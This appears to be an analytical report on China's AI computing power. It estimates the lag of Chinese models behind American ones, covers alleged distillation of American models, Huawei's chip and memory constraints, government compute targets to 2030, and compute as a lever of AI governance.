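In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the highest-rated Chinese model. Cunningham estimates that its main training run took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about the same as GPT-4's. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so he assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat-2.0. China's official total for June 2026 was equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. If all of those had worked on K3 at 30% of their rated speed, the run would have taken:

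> 2.2 million × 989 × 10^12 × 0.30 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 useful operations per second
>
> 2.4 × 10^25 ÷ (6.5 × 10^20) ≈ 37,000 seconds, or about 10 hours

According to Cunningham, the final training run may use only a fifth of the compute that a developer spends on a model, or less, because the developer first tests designs and data on smaller models. Five times the ten hours for K3's final run is about two days of China's total compute, or 0.6% of a year. China could lose half of its compute and still have far more than enough for K3. The harder problem for Moonshot is getting thousands of good chips in one place for months.

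Most AI compute doesn't belong to the developers of leading models, even in the United States. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, which had disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, had about 1.7 million H100e, or 10% to 15% of what was operating in the world. Anthropic had at least a million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI laboratories within Google and Meta, they probably had less than half of the world total. Google's cloud customers use about half of its compute, and Meta uses much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

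OpenAI alone had about as much compute as all the data centres in China, whose official total at the time was equivalent to about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Developers also use a large part of their compute for inference and most of the rest for experiments. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in January 2026 that meeting daily demand "already takes up the vast majority of our compute", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

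The effect on a national comparison can be large. Suppose Country A has a million H100e, its leading developer holds 40% of them, and that developer uses a quarter of its share for its main training runs. Country B has three million, but ten developers each hold 5%, and each uses a tenth of its share for main runs:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National total (H100e) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
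| Largest developer | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Its main training runs | 100,000 | 15,000 |

Country B has three times the compute, but its best model gets less than a sixth as much.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in 2026 run from a few weeks to about eight months. One of the most careful is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), an American government body, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine sets of problems it had chosen before seeing any results. In July the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed Kimi K3 on two indices, the ECI and the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used a leaderboard based on users' votes and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business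 Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026).

| Measure | Chinese model | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Best available | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |
| Users' votes (Stanford) | Best available | 2.7% | March 2026 |
| Government tests (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | April 2026 |
| Tests that DeepSeek chose (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months | April 2026 |
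| ECI (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | July 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | July 2026 |

The 2.7% differs from the other figures mostly because of its units. On the leaderboard, people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and the organizers turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Only the difference between two ratings has any meaning. The leading models had ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If the organizers added 1,500 points to every rating, the percentage gap would fall to 1.3%, even though the votes would be the same.

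Voters also preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI. The two models are about six ECI points apart. The best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since late 2024, so six points is about five months of progress. This conversion is rough because it uses only one pair of models, but it suggests that a 2.7% gap and a five-month lag can describe the same difference in quality.

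Other percentages have similar problems. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put it at around 3%. The trend is probably real, but on any test with a maximum score, the gap also shrinks as both countries' models approach the maximum.

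CAISI's results show how much depends on the choice of tests. GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in its comparison:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| Difficult science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

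GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model perform about equally well in mathematics, but GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead on CAISI's combined scale. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI is a US government body, and outsiders can't check its unpublished tests. But developers can't prepare their models for those tests either, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap therefore deserves more trust than DeepSeek's figure of two months.

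Kimi K3's results are also uneven. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that it ranked first in web design on the user-vote leaderboard, ahead of the newest American models. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and to tasks that models carry out by themselves. But K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on a set of very hard mathematics problems. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed to take control of the target program in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models succeeded in about 20.

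The size of the lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months counts back to when American models reached K3's score. This method can make the gap look small just after the leaders have jumped ahead. Measuring forward, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in about March 2027, a lag of 11 months. That projection depends on a trend continuing and on an estimated score for Mythos. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have been four months and eight points behind the leaders on the ECI. Gaining eight points at 14 points a year would take seven months rather than four, so the leaders have probably been improving faster than 14 points a year.

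The broad tests suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months. All of the K3 estimates are for July, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

### How long a lag to expect

Whether four to eight months is surprisingly short depends on how much time a compute deficit ought to cost. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has what the leader had 20 months ago:

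> log(10) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.7 years

But a follower does not have to use 20-month-old methods. Suppose that better methods, available to everyone, triple what each unit of compute achieves every year. The leader's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the same deficit costs less time:

> log(10) ÷ log(4 × 3) ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

To shorten their lag from 11 months to between four and eight, Chinese developers need an advantage that makes each unit of their compute two to four times as effective as the Americans'. That is a large advantage but far less than tenfold, so there is much less to explain.

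However, a single company's compute deficit can be larger than the country's. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Lin said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. At 100 times, the same calculation gives a lag of 22 months, and a Chinese developer would need a 19- to 44-fold advantage to reduce that lag to between four and eight months. Ordinary savings in compute could hardly explain an advantage that large.

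### Better methods and published research

Chinese developers have found ways to save compute. DeepSeek invented a way for models to keep less of a conversation in memory and a less compute-intensive method of training them to reason. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. It took about as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored almost 30 points higher on the ECI, by scaling01's estimate.

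But that comparison spans more than three years, during which American developers also improved their methods. If both sides can use a method that saves compute, the ratio between them doesn't change. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute find such methods faster, because testing new ideas also takes compute. Google and OpenAI produced many of the biggest advances, including the first reasoning models and the design behind nearly all current language models. DeepSeek may well use compute sparingly because it is scarce, but there is little evidence that this gives China a lasting lead in methods.

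Copying an AI advance is easier than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Followers already know that an idea works, so they can avoid testing the ideas that don't, which the leader can't.

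Published research helps China less than one might expect. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, while American companies keep most of theirs closed, so American researchers can learn a lot from China for free. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu still used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If copying had replaced research, the compute used for experiments should have fallen.

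### Training on stronger models' answers

A developer can also have a stronger model answer a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is usually called distillation. DeepSeek did it openly with its own models, using R1 to teach smaller ones from Alibaba's Qwen family. The results, as Epoch AI gives them, were:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics problems | Difficult science questions |
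|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even a very small student model kept its teacher's ability in mathematics, but not in science. Distillation therefore looks most impressive on narrow tests, and a distilled model can be weaker overall than its best scores suggest.

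In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024 through shared subscriptions and resellers that hide who is sending the requests. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

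Billions of tokens are enough for distillation to matter, even though they are a small fraction of the 35 trillion in LongCat's training data. R1 can be distilled with about four billion, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

It is harder to tell how much distillation did matter. The agencies' summary concludes that it significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, but gives no figure for either. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold difference in compute but not a tenfold one, though it calls this guess weak. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an American open model that beat similar models while using a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one of several techniques behind that result. A several-fold gain would roughly close the remaining gap in the calculation above. Unlike the other explanations, distillation also favours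 the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to distil.

Chinese replies dispute the label. Four months before the advisory, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) called distillation a widely accepted technique that American companies were relabeling as theft. The agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to the scale of its use and to the evasion of access rules. The two sides disagree more about whether the companies broke the rules than about whether distillation works.

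The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking might be a result of distillation, since a distilled model learns only from the outputs its teacher model gives it. A developer that hadn't trained its model on hacking would get the same result. K3's first place in web design is evidence against distillation, because no American model on the leaderboard was better at it. Moonshot must have added something of its own, at least in web design.

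American companies have begun to restrict access to their models, which may allow a better test of how important distillation has been. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists these restrictions among the reasons why Chinese models' lag behind American ones could grow to nine months. If the lag does grow while China's access to chips stays about the same, distillation was probably important.

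### Chips abroad

Rented chips reduce the deficit itself. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names remote access to foreign hardware, along with smuggling, as a way that Chinese developers make up for export controls. ChinaTalk's count rises from 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100e when it includes compute rented abroad. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, as assumed above, that is worth about two months:

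> log(2.8 ÷ 1.8) ÷ log(12) ≈ 0.18 years

This assumes developers use the rented chips for models as much as those at home. Renting helps, but it can't explain most of the difference.

### The case that compute matters less

Some observers conclude from Kimi K3 that compute no longer decides who has the best models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026) notes that private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, and argues that money no longer buys a decisive lead.

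Chinese models are also cheap. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro less expensive than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, Chinese models' share rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026, according to Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* (2026).

Building the best model may not be the most important goal. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for the US Congress, describes how free Chinese models let factories and logistics firms adopt AI cheaply, which produces data from real work that American developers can't easily obtain. A country could benefit considerably in this way even if its models were eight months old.

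The OpenRouter share is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT never go through OpenRouter, and its customers can switch to the cheapest model unusually easily. American data centres also run many of the Chinese models, so their popularity is little evidence of what Chinese compute can support. The investment figures cover only private money that companies disclose, and Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

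Fedasiuk gives compute some weight. He argues that the contest is moving to infrastructure and that export controls have slowed the expansion of Chinese AI without stopping its development, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a Mexican university's summary of a newspaper article.

### Where the deficit appears

The opposing view is that test scores are a poor way to detect a shortage of compute, because a developer needs a lot of compute once to train a good model but far more to use it on a large scale.

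A shortage of compute most clearly limits a company's ability to serve customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after K3's success because it lacked the compute to serve them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* similarly argues that DeepSeek's low prices are of little use to customers it can't serve.

Revenue fits this view. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Evli, citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that these figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its share.

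A lack of compute can't be the whole reason for China's low AI revenue. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had at least 2.7 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for all Chinese companies, but they earned far more. Much of China's compute goes to other firms and other uses, and Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* says that Chinese companies give many AI products away or bundle them with cloud services. Revenue therefore understates how much people in China use AI.

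Compute matters more with agents, because one customer can keep many copies of a model busy all day. A weaker model also needs more attempts to finish the same job. In the British and American hacking tests, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and the best American model completed it in seven of ten. If attempts are independent, K3 has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, slightly below the American model's chance in a single attempt. A country with a slightly worse model and a tenth of the compute therefore needs more attempts but can run fewer.

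The deficit is also large in research. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* shows that compute accounts for more than half of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu. The sums are very different, though. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while Alibaba's $53 billion averages about $4.4 billion a quarter for all its AI work. Lin complained that OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research while Chinese companies were stretched just to meet demand.

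At the same conference, speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and pointed to China's record in electric cars. But he also said that Chinese researchers were experts at getting the most out of a few chips and were still too cautious to define the next approach. These people have an interest in asking for more chips, so they may exaggerate the shortage. But telling customers that their models are behind does not help their companies. DeepSeek conceded that V4 trails the leading closed models in general knowledge, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* (2026).

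The gap between American and Chinese models could be larger than comparisons of released models suggest. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese companies released their own models immediately, a six-week delay would lengthen a five-month lag to six and a half months. Chinese companies probably hold some models back too, though scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing.

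The two views would no longer be compatible if models began to do much of the research on their successors. Each extra chip could then run another artificial researcher, so a chip shortage, which now mainly limits how many customers a company can serve, would also limit the quality of its next model. OpenAI is already moving in this direction, as the value of its researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about once a month. Epoch AI expects that automating research could widen the gap between American and Chinese models even if the ratio of the two countries' compute stays the same.

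## Forecasting from targets and growth rates

Forecasters can estimate how much computing power China will have in 2030 from the government's target or from the number of AI chips Chinese companies can make or buy. China will probably meet the target if it can get enough chips, but its share of the world's AI compute could still fall.

### The plan for 2026 to 2030

MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030, published in September 2026, starts from 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of 2025 and aims for 9,800 at the end of 2030. It doesn't give a precision. The National Data Administration reported the same starting figure at FP16, though, so the target is almost certainly in FP16 too. From June 2026, the target implies this growth:

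> 9,800 ÷ 2,185 ≈ 4.5 times as much, over four and a half years
>
> 4.5^(1 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 1.4 times a year

The official total grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. At that rate, China would reach 9,800 EFLOPS around the end of 2027, three years early. Some of that growth probably came from counting existing data centres for the first time, so the rate is a poor basis for forecasts.

The plan also projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over the five years, or $566 billion according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*. That is barely more than the 3.7 trillion yuan of the previous five years, and it must cover base stations and fibre as well as data centres. The new computing power comes to about 8.3 million H100e. At Epoch AI's price of $20,000 for a Huawei 910C, the chips alone would cost about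 $216 billion, or 38% of the planned investment. That looks affordable, especially if chips get cheaper, but it would leave less money for networks.

The plan calls for clusters of 10,000 chips and clusters of 100,000 or more, but sets no target for how many of each to build. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports both sizes, along with 52 existing sites that have more than 10,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 Huawei 910Cs would have the computing power of about 77,000 Nvidia H100s. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site passed 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and reached 300,000 in June 2025.

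### Stock and sales

The official total is a stock, meaning everything installed so far. Chip makers report sales, which add to the stock each year. A stock can keep growing quickly in percentage terms even if sales never rise, as two imaginary countries show (in millions of chips):

| Year | Country A: sales | Country A: stock | Country B: sales | Country B: stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
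| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 |

Country A's stock still grows by 33% in year 4, although the country buys no more chips than it did at the start.

China's target is close to Country A's path, and meeting it would require little more than steady construction at the present rate. China added 407 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2026, which took it to 2,592. To reach 9,800 by the end of 2030, it must add an average of 424 in each of the next 17 quarters. If it kept adding 407 a quarter, it would end 2030 with about 9,500 EFLOPS, 3% short. Replacing every chip installed before March 2025 would raise the required pace by about 10%.

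The world as a whole looks more like Country B. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This means that sales of new capacity double every nine months, which is easy to confuse with Emberson's older finding that the total stock of capacity doubles every seven months.

### China's share in 2030

The target of 9,800 EFLOPS equals about 9.9 million H100e. China's official total was about 7% of the world's stock in June 2026. Whether that share rises depends mostly on how much the rest of the world buys.

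Suppose the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did over the past year. It would go from 20 million H100e to 52 million, which means sales of 32 million. If China then hits its target exactly, its share at the end of 2030 would be:

| World sales after 2026 | World stock, end of 2030 (million H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Halve, then stay level | 116 | 8.5% |
| Stay at the 2026 level | 180 | 5.5% |
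| Grow 1.3-fold a year | 309 | 3.2% |
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 2,081 | 0.5% |

For China's share to stay at 7%, world sales would have to fall by more than a quarter and stay at that level. Even level sales are a pessimistic assumption for the industry. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so level sales would mean spending falls by nearly a quarter every year. The third row shows the result if spending stays flat.

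The scenario in the last row is almost impossible. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, spending would reach about $14 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI sped up the economy dramatically. A share of 3% to 6% is the most plausible result of meeting the target exactly.

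These shares are slightly too low, because the world figures count delivered chips and the Chinese figures count installed ones. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. The correction shrinks as growth slows, so it would raise earlier shares more than later ones and make the fall in China's share look a little steeper.

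China's share could still rise if it beats the target by a wide margin, which it has often done before.

### How earlier targets turned out

MIIT's plan for 2021 to 2025 set 20 targets, and the new plan records where several of those indicators ended up:

| Indicator | Target for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5G base stations per 10,000 people | 26 | 34.4 |
| 5G users per 100 people | 56 | 85.7 |
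| Gigabit broadband subscribers | 60 million | 240 million |
| Connected phones and devices | 4.5 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Infrastructure investment over five years | 3.7 trillion yuan | 3.7 trillion yuan |
| Industry revenue | 4.3 trillion yuan | 3.8 trillion yuan |

China beat the base station target by 32% and passed it by August 2024, more than a year early. A 2021 forecast based on the target would have been much too low, though the target was correct as a minimum. The ministry labelled 18 of the 20 targets "expected" and only two, on customer satisfaction and the prompt handling of complaints, as binding.

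The revenue target is the one that was clearly missed, assuming both plans count the same companies. The new target for 2030 is 4.1 trillion yuan, which is below the old target for 2025. State-owned operators can put up masts whether or not customers pay more, but revenue depends on what customers spend.

Forecasts of computing power need more care because the unit changed. The old plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS of data-centre computing power of all kinds. China had 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, so it needed only 7% growth in 2025 to meet the target. Officials don't appear to have published an end-2025 total in the old unit.

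MIIT's figure for intelligent computing power rose 8.3-fold when the unit changed. As a rough conversion, dividing 1,590 by 8.3 gives about 190 EFLOPS, and other kinds of computing power supplied another 190 in 2024. The total would be about 380 EFLOPS, or 27% above the target. Some of the 8.3-fold rise may reflect newly counted data centres, so the margin is uncertain, but China very probably met the target.

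Local governments seem to set cautious targets too. Guizhou, a southwestern province with many data centres, nearly tripled its computing power in 2025, to just over 150 EFLOPS, and then set a goal of only 190 EFLOPS for 2026, according to China Daily (2026). The new 5G target of 50 stations per 10,000 people is similarly modest. To reach the total of about 7 million stations, operators would need to add some 420,000 a year, fewer than they are adding now.

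The record suggests treating the 9,800 EFLOPS target as a minimum. If China beat it by 32%, as it beat the base station target, and world sales stayed level after 2026, its share would be about 7%, the same as in June 2026. However, Chinese companies can make as many base stations as the operators order, but they can't yet do that with AI chips, so the 5G record may be a poor guide to computing power.

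### What limits Huawei's output

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Huawei needs both, and in 2026 HBM is the scarcer of the two.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, the main legal source will be CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which had only just begun to produce HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

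The processors come increasingly from SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker. SMIC lacks the best machines for printing circuits and fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while Taiwan's TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

Huawei can make up for sparse circuits with a larger processor, but that lowers the yield, which is the proportion of chips that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, an AI processor of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of:

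> 0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

Each processor in Huawei's 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, while each one in the newer 950 measures about 400. By the same formula, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Real yields are probably higher, because a maker can often switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.

### From 4% to 1% of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025:

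| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's chips together equal about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most.

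For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The answer for 2028 is just under 1 million H100e, about 1% of what Nvidia would make that year. Two ratios produce the gap, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM and its advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory:

> 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
>
> 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026. By 2028 Chinese factories should have closed much of it, but Nvidia will have moved to far faster processors.

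Huawei stands to lose less than the three quarters of its position that the two percentages imply, because the 1% leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. These make up half of Huawei's chips in 2026. Together with the 950DTs that use Chinese HBM, they provide about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output, using memory that China can probably make itself. The 950PR is a limited substitute, since its slow memory suits it mainly to reading a user's question and much less to writing the answer. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips like it, but Huawei could change them if it runs short of HBM.

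The estimate for 2028 also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts on each chip, which it has yet to decide. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's output from the company's supply of HBM, and assumes 256 gigabytes on each of its main chips that year. Reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to about 1,000. At 512 gigabytes, the same memory would supply only half as many chips, and Huawei's share would roughly double to 2%. CXMT's expansion matters just as much, because Huawei's output in the model is almost proportional to it. Even allowing for such errors, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei in every year to 2028.

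None of these percentages is China's share of the world's compute, because they leave out foreign suppliers other than Nvidia and China's sources other than Huawei. China's official total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS, or 1 million H100e, in the first nine months of 2026. Huawei's output for those months would be about 660,000 H100e if it produced chips at an even pace through the year. Unless many of the additions were older chips that data centres reported late, about a third of the increase came from other Chinese makers or from abroad.

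### The case for faster growth

The best argument against a low forecast is that Chinese memory production may grow rapidly after 2028. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China makes 18 times as much HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028, but one year's production would exceed MIIT's target for all computing power installed in China.

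If Chinese HBM output instead stopped growing in 2028, the target would be harder to reach. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other chip designers compete with Huawei for the same memory, so they add less to total output than their number suggests. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by 2028. If its rivals used their share as efficiently as Huawei, all Chinese makers could produce about 1.4 million H100e a year, or 4.2 million from 2028 to 2030. China was 7.3 million short of its target in September 2026, so production before 2028, chips with slower memory and imports would have to supply the other 3.1 million or so. This is possible but leaves little room to exceed the target.

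Chip stacking will probably come too late to affect the result. Huawei plans to stack one layer of circuits on another, which it calls LogicFolding, and says this raised the density of a 2026 phone chip by 54%. The first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Both layers have to work, so a stack of two phone processors, each with a 70% yield, succeeds about half the time, while a stack of two 800-square-millimetre processors would succeed about 1% of the time. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, with denser circuits in each layer.

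China has an advantage in electricity. At the 480 H100e per megawatt that Huawei's Horinger campus achieves, the whole 2030 target would need about 21 gigawatts, or about 180 billion kilowatt-hours over a full year. China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to China Information News, so less than five months of growth at that rate would cover the target. *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, by 郑 and 牟, describes power costs for data centres in Hohhot, the city nearest Horinger, as among the lowest in the country.

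Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100e of computing power at Horinger would cost about $900 a year. The 910Cs that provide that computing power would cost about $5,200 a year if the owner spread their price over five years. Free electricity would therefore cut the combined cost by only about 15%.

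Imports could change the forecast faster than anything else, and finished chips are more likely to do so than smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese makers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. But about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s would provide as much computing power as all the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM that year, and Nvidia makes that many chips of all kinds in less than a month.

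## What compute and network figures say about governance leverage

Governance leverage is the ability of one or more governments to change who can build or run AI and on what terms. Leverage over Chinese AI depends mostly on who controls the supply of new chips. China's total computing power is a weak indicator of that control, and its number of 5G base stations is an even weaker one.

### Why compute looks governable

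Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard argument. AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people have rights that limit what a government can do with them. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The paper rates the four inputs like this:

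| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable (someone can keep others from using it) | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supplied by few companies | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

A government that uses these properties can see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to develop it, and stop those who break the rules. The ratings are judgements, and some fit China better than others.

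Large data centres are detectable, as the satellite study of Huawei's Horinger campus showed. But estimates of the computing power inside still span a fourfold range, and satellite images can't show who is using the chips or what for.

Sastry and colleagues point out that compute is excludable, because whoever has a chip can disconnect everyone else from it. Washington can block the sale of a chip to a Chinese buyer, but after a sale the buyer controls it. If a Chinese company rents the same chip in Malaysia, the owner can still cut off the company's access. Renting therefore leaves the United States with more lasting control than selling does, although the company gets the same compute either way.

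Chips are easy to count and hard to add up, as China's official total showed when it rose more than eightfold in three months, mostly because the unit changed. American export rules use a sturdier unit called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

> FP16: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
>
> FP8: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

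If MIIT reported compute in TPP, switching from FP16 to FP8 would barely change the total. But TPP, like H100e, ignores memory, so it understates how useful chips such as the H20 are for inference.

The AI chip supply chain is as concentrated as the paper describes, which gives leverage to any government that can give orders to its few companies. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But China is building a second chain, in which Huawei designs chips, SMIC makes them and CXMT supplies memory. That chain is much smaller and also has few companies, and all of them are under Beijing's jurisdiction, so Beijing has the leverage over it.

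### Two countries with a million chips each

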